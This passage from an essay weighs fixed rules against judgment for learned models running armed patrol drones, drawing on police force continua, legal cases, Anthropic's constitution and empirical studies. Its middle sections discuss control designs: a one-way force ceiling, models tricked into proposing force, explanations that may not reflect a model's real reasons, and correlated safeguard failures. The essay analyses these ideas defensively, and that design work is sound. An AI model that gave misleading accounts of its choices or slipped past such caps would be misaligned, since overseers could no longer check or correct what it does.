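Their other reason concerns how training works. Teaching a model even a narrow behavior often changes its wider character, they write. Suppose developers train Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good. Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping, and carry that trait into quite different conversations. Similarly, if developers rewarded a patrol drone's learned model for completing the sequence of warnings whether or not anyone could hear them, the model might learn that a defensible record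 matters more than being understood.

The example about emotional conversations is hypothetical, and Askell and colleagues present the general claim as their current understanding. The claim concerns only rules that developers train into a model without explaining them. A separate program that blocks the spray, like Arkin's governor, doesn't teach the model anything about its character unless developers also train the model against that program.

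Anthropic wrote its constitution for its general-access models, not for police robots, and it has specialized models that don't fully fit the document. Speaking personally in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026) described the constitution as closer to a guide to raising a model than a law for the model to follow. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to design weapons or to develop or operate weapons software. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new controls, in force since November 12, on Claude taking physical actions autonomously. InternetUA's *Anthropic заборонила ображати Claude* (2026) reported that the new policy bars customers from using Claude to arm drones or to decide whom to investigate, detain or charge.

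The constitution's own reasoning may favor rules for armed machines. It says rules make the most sense when errors are very costly, when individual judgment may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A drone with pepper spray could meet all three conditions. It can injure people, there is little evidence about its judgment in the field, and everyone it confronts has a reason to talk it out of acting. The constitution also says Claude should be cautious about acting alone on suspicion of wrongdoing because Claude often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and may repeat an error across many conversations. A fleet of drones running one model would have much the same weaknesses.

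### Excuses after the event

Critics object that a vague standard lets people excuse bad force afterwards. Almost any blow can sound reasonable in a report by the person who struck it, and the decision models may help officers write such reports. The Police Executive Research Forum lists as a benefit that officers can use the five steps as a template for explaining their actions, and British police report that doing so has made them much more credible in court. The College of Policing promises to support officers who decided reasonably in the circumstances, even if harm resulted.

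The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* warns departments against writing that officers "shall exhaust all means" before using deadly force, because such wording could impose a heavier burden than the law does and make justified force harder to defend in court. This warning gives critics further grounds for objection, since police organizations have an interest in keeping that burden light.

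Supporters reply that the steps give a reviewer more to check. Under a ceiling, she only compares the level of force with the level of resistance, while a decision model lets her ask what information was available, which alternatives the officer considered, and whether he reassessed as things changed. The officers who hurt Dethorne Graham in *Graham v. Connor* would have had to explain how they responded to his friend's account of the diabetes. The reply works if reviewers have video or witnesses to check the officer's account against, and if they are willing to reject that account.

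It works less well for a learned model. The model can produce a fluent paragraph for each of the five steps, but the paragraphs may leave out whatever actually led to its choice, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as testimony. She can instead run the same model again on the same scene with one fact changed, which is impossible with an officer. If removing the friend's explanation doesn't change the response, the model wasn't using it.

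### Treating similar people differently

Judgment can also let prejudice influence decisions. The American lesson plan lists warning signs of an attack that include direct eye contact, a darkening face and stop-start movement. Changes of color are harder to see on some skin tones than on others, and people with certain disabilities may move in ways that look like a threat. The plan also lists "willingness to listen" as a relevant factor, but a deaf man could seem unwilling to listen because he can't hear the officer. Officers also ask about past arrests, so they may be warier of someone the police have often stopped.

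Defenders of judgment answer that a table can be unfair in the opposite way, by treating different people the same. The deaf man and a defiant trespasser both fall in the row for ignoring orders, because the table doesn't account for whether a person can hear. And the bias may return when software estimates resistance, since it has to interpret many of the same faces and movements.

Testers can check a learned model with thousands of pairs of recordings that differ only in the person's skin color, clothing or accent. If the responses to a pair differ, the model has a fault, even if the testers disagree about the right response. This partly answers the complaint that nobody can test a decision that isn't fixed in advance, but the method finds only the differences that somebody thought to look for. Testers still tend to need rules to judge whether the responses are good. Semafor's *Anthropic's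 AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers split the constitution into 205 rules to test Claude models against it, and found that newer models trained on it broke the rules much less often than older ones.

### The rail yard under the decision model

Suppose a learned model runs the rail-yard drone and follows the five steps. It has given two orders, and the man hasn't moved. He is standing between the tracks at night with a small dark object in his hand, and he hasn't reacted to sound. It would be an assumption that he is ignoring the orders, since he could be deaf. The drone has no sensor for deafness, but it can try a signal other than sound and request the train times from the control room.

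Assessing the risk reveals a danger that the escalation table leaves out. The most urgent question is when the next train is due, which does not depend on how much the man is resisting. The object is still unidentified, but even if it were a gun, he isn't pointing it at anyone, and nobody is nearby for him to shoot.

The man is trespassing, which is a minor offense, and the railway may have no legal authority to spray him for it. Even if it has that authority, spraying him would be disproportionate, because less injurious options are available and a blinded man on a railway track is in more danger than before. The other options include stopping the trains, sending a guard, waiting, and flying around in front of him to flash the lamp.

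So the control room holds the trains. The drone flies to where he can see it, keeping its distance, and flashes the lamp. He looks up, points to his ear and shakes his head. The model starts again with this information and lights an arrow toward the gate, and he walks out.

A worse model could follow the same five steps and decide badly. It might treat his silence as defiance, count the defiance as evidence of hostile intent, and take the object for a weapon. It would then find spray necessary and proportionate, and write a clear account of why.

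## Judgment within fixed limits, and no machine force at all

Good procedure alone won't keep a bad model from spraying the deaf man in the rail yard. One remedy is to let the model make smaller decisions within a written limit that only a person can exceed. A more drastic remedy is to remove the spray from the drone.

### Davis on discretion

Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, wrote in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that a public officer has discretion whenever the effective limits on her power leave her free to choose among possible courses of action or inaction. This definition covers things the law forbids but nobody stops her from doing, as well as doing nothing, as police often do about minor offenses.

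Davis didn't want to abolish discretion, since no government could run without it. The aim was to cut out the unnecessary part, and Davis found plenty of that in American policing, where patrol officers decided in practice which laws to enforce and against whom. The book proposes three kinds of control:

- Confining discretion means setting its outer boundary. For a patrol drone, this could be a ceiling on force, a list of permitted equipment and a map of where it may fly.
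- Structuring discretion means guiding the choices inside the boundary, for instance through published policies, stated reasons and open precedents. The five steps of the Critical Decision-Making Model do this for police officers.
- Checking discretion means having somebody else review the choice, such as a superior or a court.

Davis also advised officials who can't yet word a general rule to publish hypothetical cases, each with an answer and the reasons for it. A city could publish two hundred such cases, including a deaf trespasser and a woman gripping a railing, and state the most force each would justify. Protesters could look up the case closest to their own plans, and engineers could test a learned model on all of them before every software update.

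### A ceiling that only a person can raise

Put together, these controls suggest a design that works in one direction. The table sets a ceiling, the model may always choose less, and only a named person may authorize more:

1. Software estimates the person's resistance, *r*, and looks up the ceiling, *c*(*r*).
2. A learned model considers the whole scene and proposes a response, *m*.
3. A separate program lets through whichever is milder, so that *f* = min(*m*, *c*(*r*)).
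4. If the situation seems to need more, the drone sends a request to a particular person on duty. The ceiling stays where it is until that person agrees.
5. The log records the estimate, the proposal, the response and the name of anyone who raised the limit.

The table would allow pepper spray against the frightened 80-year-old who pulls her arm away, but the model can detect her age and confusion and propose speaking to her calmly, and the program permits the milder response. If someone provokes or tricks the model into proposing spray against a protester who has gone limp, the program reduces the response to whatever the table allows for passive resistance.

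The program in the third step resembles Arkin's governor without its obligations, so the drone never has to use force. It also has something in common with Anthropic's constitution, which allows judgment within a few absolute prohibitions.

A ceiling that is too low causes delay. If a man calmly pours gasoline along the wall of an occupied building, software that estimates resistance from posture and movement may classify him as merely ignoring orders, because he isn't struggling with anyone. The drone could then only talk until its supervisor answered.

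Letting the model use less force than the limit allows also creates room for discrimination. Davis warned that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate," a line the Supreme Court later quoted in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987). Suppose that when people pull away, the model reasons patiently with those in business suits but sprays those in hooded sweatshirts as soon as the table permits. Every response stays within the limit, so the log shows no breach. An auditor would need paired recordings of similar encounters to find the problem.

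### When both safeguards make the same mistake

The formula seems to offer two layers of protection, because a person who deserves no force gets sprayed only if the software overrates his resistance and the model also proposes too much. How much protection that gives depends on whether the two errors tend to occur together. For errors *A* and *B*, the chance of both is

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*).

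If the classifier overestimates resistance in 1 encounter in 100, and the model's errors are just as rare and independent of the classifier's, both are wrong in 1 encounter in 10,000. But both use the same dark video, so if the classifier mistakes a phone for a gun, the model probably will too. If the model repeats 80% of the classifier's mistakes, both are wrong in 1 encounter in 125.

Engineers can reduce the overlap by giving the two programs different sensors, or by keeping the ceiling at voice and lamp until a second look from another angle confirms the first. Neither measure removes the dependence on *r*, and a supervisor who watches the same video may see a gun too.

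A limit on what the machine carries doesn't depend on its sensors. A drone without pepper spray can't spray anyone, even if it mistakes a person's phone for a weapon.

### One minute to decide

The human approver is the other weak point. On March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both men on board. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A person approved the launch but did not correct the computer's mistake.

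Psychologists have found the same weakness in calmer conditions. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag more often than those without it. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

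A one-way design helps modestly here because silence counts as a refusal, so the ceiling stays in place when a supervisor is busy, asleep or unsure. A supervisor miles from a rail yard can ask for another look without putting themselves in danger, unlike the Patriot crew, who feared for their lives if they waited.

Agencies can make approval more than a formality. The screen could show the raw video before the software's label, so that the supervisor forms her own view first. Trainers could include staged requests that should be refused, and count how many she grants. If she grants all of them, she may be approving real requests without scrutiny too. She would get fewer requests than if she had to approve every response, so boredom should be less likely to make her approve them without thinking. But she would come to each one without knowing what had happened in the previous ten minutes.

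Fifteen seconds is a short time under any procedure, so the officer who authorizes force by a school drone will have to rely on what the teacher who pressed the button can tell him and what the pilot's camera shows.

### The case against any machine force

People who oppose any use of force by machines think that capping it addresses the wrong problem. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School, made the case against machine force to robot designers in *"Hands Up, Don't Shoot!"* (2016). The title is a chant from the protests that followed the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Asaro accepts that engineers might build a robot that recognizes raised hands, but applying the legal limits on force takes much more, since they depend on what a person intends, how dangerous he is and whether something milder would work. He calls the question of whether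 and how to build violence into a robot's dealings with people the "deadly design problem," and asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent or lethal force against humans.

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, reached a similar view from human rights law in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016). Under the laws of war, a soldier may generally attack an enemy fighter because of his status, even if he is doing nothing threatening at the time. A police officer must justify force by what the particular person is doing, and has a duty to protect everyone present, including the suspect. The force must be necessary, meaning nothing milder would do, and proportionate, meaning its harm can't outweigh the harm it prevents. Heyns concluded that there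 are stronger reasons to keep fully autonomous weapons out of policing than out of war.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made the broadest version of the case in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (April 2025). They argue that autonomous weapons would threaten the right to life because a machine can't recognize the subtle signs of whether force is a last resort. They also warn that people may stay away from protests if armed machines will be monitoring them, and that building and running such weapons could involve mass collection of personal data.

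This case rests partly on a prediction about what machines can do, and such predictions can become outdated. In 2016 no machine could have followed Graham's friend's explanation about the diabetes and seen why it mattered. Today's learned models can easily follow it in text, though that is far from being able to judge a struggling man through a drone's camera. The argument also sometimes implies that human officers judge better than they do, since the officers who hurt Graham all had human understanding.

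The argument from dignity applies even to a machine that makes no mistakes. On this view, a machine that decides to kill reduces a person to a set of data points, because it can't grasp what a life is worth, and its target can't plead with anyone who might relent. Heyns gave this argument great weight, and so does Human Rights Watch. A skeptic can reply that a man wrongly shot is no better off because a human chose to shoot him, and that a bored pilot in another state may give him little thought. That reply has some force, but it assumes that only the result of the decision matters, which few people believe about a criminal trial. The dignity argument is strongest for killing. It is less clear how much of it applies to pepper spray, or why it would apply only to physical force when software already fines people without human review.

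The last main argument is that nobody can be held responsible for the result. An operator may have been unable to foresee what the machine would do, its programmers were far away and meant no harm, and punishing the machine would be pointless. Human Rights Watch argues that victims would therefore lose their right to a remedy. A legislature could partly solve this by making the agency pay for every injury its machines cause, whoever was at fault. Victims would then be compensated, but they still might not find anyone who had decided to hurt them and could be made to justify it, unless a named person had raised the limit, as in the one-way design.

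These critics want different prohibitions. Heyns objected to weapons without "meaningful human control." He thought a machine under such control could improve an officer's choices, but should also make her more responsible for them. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty banning both autonomous weapons that lack such control and those that target people. Asaro calls for a moratorium in which researchers would stop earlier, at the design stage. The school drones might pass Heyns's test, because a pilot steers and an officer gives authorization. But it's unclear whether the officer's control is meaningful at that speed, a difficulty the Patriot crew also had.

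### A machine with no life to defend

The best reply to these critics starts from the fact that a machine doesn't need to defend itself. Much of the force police use is self-defense, or what an officer under stress takes for self-defense. Arkin has argued that battlefield robots could act more cautiously than soldiers because they don't need to protect themselves, and so don't have to shoot first when unsure of a target.

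The argument fits policing even better. A robot can walk up to a man with a knife, ask him what is wrong and let him stab it. It can wait outside a bathroom door for nine hours. If the man smashes it, the agency loses equipment, which is a much smaller loss than a dead suspect or a wounded officer. A rule that damage to the machine never raises *r* would make this restraint mandatory.

However, this is an odd reason to arm the machine. If a robot can safely wait for the man with the knife, it can wait unarmed, and a police department can get the same benefit by sending a robot with a camera and a loudspeaker. A special weapons team tried a robot with a camera and siren for five months and judged it suitable for hostage negotiation. The rail-yard drone got the deaf man off the track without needing its spray.

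Waiting is harmful only when someone else is in danger. The argument for arming a machine therefore depends on situations like a school shooting, where more people may die with each minute of delay.

### Robots against a simulated school shooter

An experiment at Pennsylvania State University tested whether a robot without a gun, a shock weapon or pepper spray could help during a school shooting. McClurg (2025) describes it in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*. McClurg worked with Alan Wagner, who had earlier helped Arkin build the "responsibility advisor" for military robots. The participants were male university students and faculty, because nearly all school shooters are male. Each put on a headset, toured a virtual copy of Columbine High School in Colorado, and then had five minutes to shoot as many simulated students and teachers as he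 could.

Two robots, one on each floor, tried to get in his way. They moved at up to 130 percent of his walking speed. Some followed him at a distance of five meters, while others predicted where he would be five seconds later and raced there. Some did nothing more than turn up. Others had a siren and flashing lights, and the best-equipped also released a puff of smoke every second. The study compared five conditions with 30 men in each:

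| Condition | Average number of victims |
|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 |
| Robot moves in front of him | 32.1 |
| Moves in front, with siren and lights | 29.2 |
| Follows at a distance, with siren, lights and smoke | 24.8 |
| Moves in front, with siren, lights and smoke | 18.8 |

The last robot cut the number of victims by 46.6 percent compared with no robot. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the smoke. Adding it to the siren and lights lowered the average number of victims from 29.2 to 18.8, a difference that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. When both robots had smoke, moving in front rather than following made no statistically significant difference. All four robot conditions together averaged 25.5 percent fewer victims than no robot, but that result fell just short of significance after the correction.

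The men looked at the robot most when it had a siren and lights but no smoke, yet they still shot 29 people on average. Smoke probably worked more by making people harder to see than by distracting the men.

McClurg is inconsistent about the 30 men in the comparison with no robot, saying in one place that they belonged to the study and in another that they came from an earlier one. If they came from an earlier study, the men weren't randomly assigned to face a robot or not, and other differences between the groups could explain part of the 46.6 percent. The comparison between smoke and no smoke doesn't have this problem.

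The robots also had advantages that no school could give them. Cameras gave them the shooter's exact location, their sensors never failed, and nobody had to work out which of several running people held the gun. The researchers didn't measure whether smoke would slow down children trying to escape. They do suggest that a future robot might escalate as the shooter gets closer to victims, from following to blocking or from lights to smoke. This escalation would depend on the danger to other people and would not include the spray, the Taser or the gun.

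### Bills, a veto and treaty talks

Massachusetts has come closer than most states to banning armed robots. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to manufacture, sell, possess or operate a robot that carries a weapon, with at least 18 months in custody for a first offense. Weapons include anything designed to threaten, injure or incapacitate a person, such as chemical irritants. The ban would cover both robots that follow commands and robots that react to their own sensors, so no court would have to decide how autonomous a machine was. The bill would also forbid anyone, even someone acting with official authority, from using a robot to physically restrain a person.

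The bill exempts the US military, the National Guard and defense contractors working within their contracts, and the state attorney general could grant waivers for purposes such as education. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal or imminent threats, but the bill's wording is narrower. Police could use them on explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and to test and train for those uses. The exception doesn't mention force against a person, so Florida's pepper-gel drones would be illegal in a Massachusetts school. The Dallas bomb would be a harder case because it went off against a wall, which a department might call destroying property.

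The state House passed the bill 155–1 on May 20, 2026. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* notes that the robot maker Boston Dynamics also testified in favor of the Senate version. But the formal session ended on July 31, and a month later LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the Senate's Ways and Means Committee, so it was not in force. In *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, dated November 30, Guariglia (2026) wrote that lawmakers and residents across the country were realizing that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots.

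Both chambers of California's legislature passed a ban, AB 2681, with no votes against, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024), the bill deliberately made no exception for police. Newsom objected that officers sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of a barricaded building with less-lethal force. A person chooses the force in that example, so we can infer little from the veto about what Newsom would think of software making that choice.

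By contrast, a US Senate bill, S. 4309, the Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act, would set up a trial of drones for police to use against active shooters indoors. A Republican from West Virginia introduced it on April 15, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day, but it had gone no further by the end of the month. Bill Sponsor's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026) summarizes it as prohibiting armed drones and requiring the drones to carry nonlethal weapons. Both can be true only if "armed" means lethally armed. A drone with pepper spray would then count as unarmed under the Senate bill, though its owner could go to prison under the Massachusetts one. The title also uses "de-escalation" loosely, since in police training the term means using time, distance and talk to reduce the need for force.

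In November 2026, a week of United Nations talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries did not commit to binding rules, although Brazil, Austria and five others had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. Decisions at the talks require consensus, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

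Even a strong agreement would probably not have covered police. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which governs armed conflict, and its amended first article expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a separate treaty, forbids armies to use tear gas or pepper spray as a method of warfare but lets governments use them for domestic law enforcement.

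## Whether written limits reduce police force

International law regulates little of domestic policing, so limits on armed patrol machines will usually come from state law or the agency that runs them. American police departments have been writing such limits for their human officers for half a century, and researchers have counted the shootings, injuries, complaints and car chases that followed.

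Distinguishing a policy's form from its strictness helps in interpreting those counts. The form may be a ladder that matches responses to levels of resistance, a flat ban, or a general standard. Strictness is how little force the policy permits in a given situation. If departments A and B both have ladders, A's is stricter if *c*ₐ(*r*) ≤ *c*ᵦ(*r*) at every level of resistance and A's limit is lower for at least one. A one-line ban on shooting at cars has no levels, yet it may be stricter than either ladder. If force falls after a department adopts a strict new ladder, the cause could be the ladder format or its strictness, and many arguments about force continua fail to distinguish the two.

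### One country, 123 orderings

*Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes* (Terrill, Paoline and Ingram, 2011) surveyed 1,083 American police and sheriffs' departments by mail, and 662 replied. Of the 641 that said whether they used a force continuum, 80.8 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of those (73.4 percent) had a linear one, with responses in ascending order. About a tenth used a matrix, which is a grid of resistance against force, and about a tenth used a wheel, with the options arranged around the officer. More than 90 percent of the largest departments replied but fewer than 40 percent of the smallest, so the figures best describe mid-sized and large departments. The figures also date from 2006 and 2007, before the national police organizations advised against continua in 2020, and the share of departments using one may have changed since.

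Most departments ranked talk as the lowest level of force and guns as the highest, but they disagreed about nearly everything in between. Among the 476 departments that described their ranking in enough detail, Terrill and colleagues found 123 different orderings, or 59 after merging entries that repeated the same kind of force on several levels. Roughly 30 percent placed pepper spray with painful holds, another 30 percent with punches and kicks, and just over a third with batons. Twelve departments ranked it as low as a guiding hand, and six put it on the same level as a firearm.

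The United States has no standard force continuum, so a company that sells one model of patrol drone to fifty cities can't load one. Someone has to decide where chemical spray ranks on the continuum, and until 2011 there was little evidence about which placement worked better.

### Eight departments compared

Terrill and colleagues then tried to get that evidence from eight departments in mid-sized and large cities. Six had linear designs, one had a matrix and one had a wheel. They collected two years of records on force, injuries and complaints from each department and surveyed its patrol officers.

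They measured force both relative to workload (calls, arrests and reported crimes) and relative to the resistance that officers met. The second measure rests on the same idea as Geoffrey Alpert and Roger Dunham's older "force factor," which subtracts the highest level of resistance in an encounter from the highest level of force. On the five-row table used earlier, an officer who strikes a man with a baton (row 4) for pulling his arm away (row 3) scores +1, and an officer who only talks to him (row 1) scores −2.

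In this table, 1 marks the department with the lowest figure, so low numbers are good throughout.

| Department | Design | Force per workload | Force relative to resistance | Injuries to the public | Injuries to officers | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus | Linear | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Charlotte-Mecklenburg | Linear | 2 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Portland | Linear | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 (tie) |
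| Albuquerque | Linear | 4 | 6 | 3 | No data | 2 |
| Colorado Springs | Wheel | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| St. Petersburg | Matrix | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Fort Wayne | Linear | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 (tie) |
| Knoxville | Linear | 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

No policy design did best on every measure. Columbus officers used the least force relative to resistance and were injured the least, but the department had the second-highest rate of complaints. Colorado Springs, which used a wheel, had the least force relative to its workload but the most complaints. St. Petersburg, which used a matrix, had the fewest injuries to the public and the fewest complaints, but its officers rated their policy the least useful of the eight. Knoxville's officers liked their policy the most but were injured the most. Terrill and colleagues wouldn't endorse or condemn any of the policies and admitted to "a sense of letdown."

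The designs also differ less than their names suggest. Colorado Springs put deadly force next to a soft grip on its wheel so that officers wouldn't think in steps, but the policy's text still matched rising levels of force to rising levels of resistance. Columbus listed eight levels of force but, unlike a full ladder, never linked them to resistance. Columbus ranked first on proportion, but that looseness probably doesn't explain why, since Fort Wayne's list was almost as loose and ranked seventh.

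Eight cities are too few to separate the effects of a policy from other differences between the cities. Only Colorado Springs had a wheel, and it also had the lowest poverty rate of the eight, so that or anything else unusual about the city could explain the wheel's results. Complaint rates depend partly on how easy it is to complain. Officers reported their own use of force, and each department had its own form and review procedure.

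A bigger limitation is that the study can't show whether a department does better with a continuum or without one, because it only compares different continuums with each other. The researchers had planned to include two departments with no continuum, but most such departments were too small or didn't record force systematically, and the two suitable ones declined to take part.

### Strictness without a change of form

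The eight ladders differed in strictness, even between cities that both had linear continua. In Albuquerque, officers could use pepper spray or a shock weapon on someone who was only refusing verbally. In Charlotte-Mecklenburg, officers could use no more than soft hands and painful holds against passive resistance. They could use spray only against defensive resistance, such as pulling away, and a shock weapon only against more than that.

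Terrill and Paoline (2017), in *Police Use Of Less Lethal Force*, examined 3,340 incidents from three American agencies whose policies differed in strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than officers under the more permissive ones, and this held across their analyses. Alpert and Dunham found a similar pattern on a smaller scale in the 1990s. Officers in Miami-Dade, Florida, used less force on average than the resistance they met, while officers in Eugene and Springfield, Oregon, used more. Both patterns matched the officers' training and instructions.

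Confounding is an even bigger problem with three agencies than with eight. A chief who writes a strict policy may also hire calmer recruits, promote sergeants who dislike rough arrests and read every report. The policy would then be as much a result of the department's carefulness as a cause of it. The 3,340 cases also all involved force, so they provide little evidence about encounters that ended without it.

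Still, the finding is the best direct evidence that strictness matters for everyday force, and earlier observation suggests where a limit would have the most effect. In the early 2000s, Terrill analyzed encounters that researchers had watched in Indianapolis and St. Petersburg. Officers were generally patient with people who resisted, often giving them several chances to comply. They were more likely to use force beyond the level of resistance when the person wasn't resisting at all. A limit is lowest in those cases, so it would have stopped some of that force while restricting little else.

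However, less force doesn't guarantee fewer injuries. Albuquerque ranked sixth on proportion, yet it had the third-lowest injuries to the public and the second-lowest rate of complaints. Charlotte-Mecklenburg placed weapons higher on its force ladder and had the most injured citizens. The reason may be that officers who aren't allowed to spray a struggling man have to wrestle him, which injures people, but two cities aren't enough to establish this.

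### Rungs out of order

An escalation ladder also depends on its levels being in order of severity. Mourtgos, Adams and Baty (2021) describe a test of whether they are in *Police use-of-force policies should be replaced*. They gathered every incident of non-lethal force, more than 700, in one large metropolitan department in 2018. The department used one of the most common American force continua, in which officers meet passive resistance with soft physical force, and active aggression with spray, batons and Tasers.

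Analysts of such data usually number the rungs 1, 2, 3 and so on, which assumes that the order is right and the steps are equal. Mourtgos and colleagues instead used categorical regression with optimal scaling, which estimates a score for each type of force from the resistance officers faced when they used it. The scores did not climb in the same order as the rungs, as they would have if the ladder described practice. Pepper spray scored below physical force such as pushing, punching and kicking, while physical force, the baton and the Taser had very similar scores.

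These scores describe which tools officers used against which behavior. They don't measure pain or danger, so an officer who ignored the policy would affect them as much as a policy that ranked the tools badly. The data also cover only one department in one year. But Mourtgos and colleagues point to research in which members of the public had trouble distinguishing the severity of different less-lethal options, and to the lack of agreement among departments. They suspect that newer weapons may have been placed high on the ladder partly because they were new.

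Mourtgos reports in *Challenging the Ordinality of Police Use-of-Force Policy* that ranking physical force below less-lethal tools was associated with more injuries to officers and fewer to the people they confronted. All the officers in the data worked under one policy, so the finding comes from comparing incidents, not departments with different rankings. Other research doesn't show the same trade-off everywhere. Terrill and colleagues describe a 2007 study of two agencies, which found that shock weapons reduced injuries to both sides in one agency. In the other, shock weapons made no difference, but pepper spray did.

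A drone can't be injured as an officer can, so a city could rank its force options purely by the harm they do to people. But a drone also has no hands, so it can't use the guiding grip that is the second level of most police force continuums. Its next option after a voice and a lamp may be a chemical sprayed in the eyes. If a city copied its officers' continuum into a drone, the drone couldn't carry out the gentlest kinds of physical contact on it.

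Disagreement over which kinds of force are more severe is also a problem for the ceiling *f* ≤ *c*(*r*), which requires responses to be ranked. A program that allows the milder of two proposals needs the same ranking, for example to compare spray with a shove. A simple fix is to replace the single maximum with a list of permitted tools for each level of resistance, *P*(*r*), and have the software check that *f* is on the list, so that nobody has to rank the two. St. Petersburg's matrix, which marked the allowed combinations with checks, worked much like this.

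Mourtgos and colleagues go further, arguing that departments should drop the continuum and guide officers by the legal test of objective reasonableness, as the national police organizations recommend. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. It is a good reason to stop ranking a Taser one level above a punch, which a department could do by merging the middle levels of the continuum. The boundaries between talking to a person and hurting him, or between a baton and a gun, don't depend on how those middle levels are arranged. They also didn't compare the department with one that relied on the legal test alone.

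### New York's shooting rules

The firmer evidence comes from rules that leave ladders aside and forbid particular acts. In August 1972 the New York City Police Department issued an order on when officers could fire their guns. State law already limited shooting to defending life and arresting people for certain violent felonies. The order went further:

- Officers had to use the minimum force that would do the job, and to try every other reasonable means before firing.
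- They could not fire where the shot might endanger innocent people.
- They could not fire warning shots.
- They could not fire to summon help, unless their own safety was in danger.
- They could not fire at or from a moving vehicle unless the people in the other vehicle were using deadly force by some means other than the vehicle itself.

The first rule and most of the second are really standards. The other three are close to bright-line rules, which leave little room for argument over whether somebody broke them.

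In *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion* (1978), James Fyfe, who worked at the city's police academy, compared the 85 weeks before the order with the 176 weeks after it. The number of officers who fired their guns fell from 18.4 a week to 12.9, or by about 30 percent. The steepest drop was in shots to prevent or end a crime, which usually meant shooting at someone running away. The number of officers who fired for that reason fell from 3.9 a week to 0.6, or from 2.0 to about 0.5 if those who fired only warning shots are left out. Police killed 1.6 people a week before the order and 1.0 after it.

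Injuries to officers in these incidents fell from 4.4 a week to 2.5, and line-of-duty deaths fell from 16 in the first period to 14 in the second, which was twice as long. Critics had expected the rules to get officers killed by making them hesitate.

A drop in violent crime doesn't explain the decline in police shootings. Between 1971 and 1975, annual arrests for violent felonies in New York rose from about 30,000 to 39,000 and homicides stayed high, while police shooting incidents fell from 630 to 448. Arrests per shooting incident rose from 48 to 87.

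Other explanations are harder to dismiss. Shootings had been climbing steeply and peaked in May and June of 1972, two months before the order, so some decline was likely in any case. Fyfe had no reliable figures from before 1971 to show what was normal. Attacks on police by the radical Black Liberation Army were most frequent in the earlier period, which might explain some of the drop in officers hurt. According to a fact sheet from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), the number of New York officers shot and injured peaked in 1973, after the order, and the department gives much of the credit for the later decline to a 1969 procedure for documenting shootings and learning from them.

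The order also set up a review board under the department's highest-ranking officer, which examined every shot. By August 1976 it had ruled on 2,155 shootings. It found about 71 percent within the law and the guidelines, sent officers for retraining in 18 percent, and recommended discipline in nearly 8 percent and criminal charges in about 1 percent. Because the rules and the board started on the same day, nobody can say how much the rules would have achieved without the board, or how much each rule contributed. The Police Executive Research Forum, or PERF (2020), links the ban on shooting at vehicles to an immediate sharp reduction in shootings, but four other rules took effect at the same time.

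After the ban on warning shots, more officers reported firing into the air by accident, often because they had "tripped on curbs" while chasing someone. The board usually recommended punishment for a warning shot and a retraining class for an accident. Overall, the number of accidental shooters rose from 56 in the first period to 201 in the longer second period, an increase of about 70 percent in the weekly rate. Fyfe thought the curb stories probably reflected a change in reporting more than a change in behavior. Any bright-line rule carries this risk of relabeling, because the person whose conduct is in question often supplies the facts used to decide whether they broke the rule.

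### After Tennessee v. Garner

Until *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), police in many states could shoot any fleeing suspect whom they believed guilty of a felony. English judges had devised that rule when most felonies carried the death penalty and constables had no guns. *Garner* arose after a Memphis officer killed an unarmed teenager running from a burglary. The Supreme Court set a national limit, holding that police may not use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect unless it is necessary and they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The ban still depends on officers' judgment of the threat.

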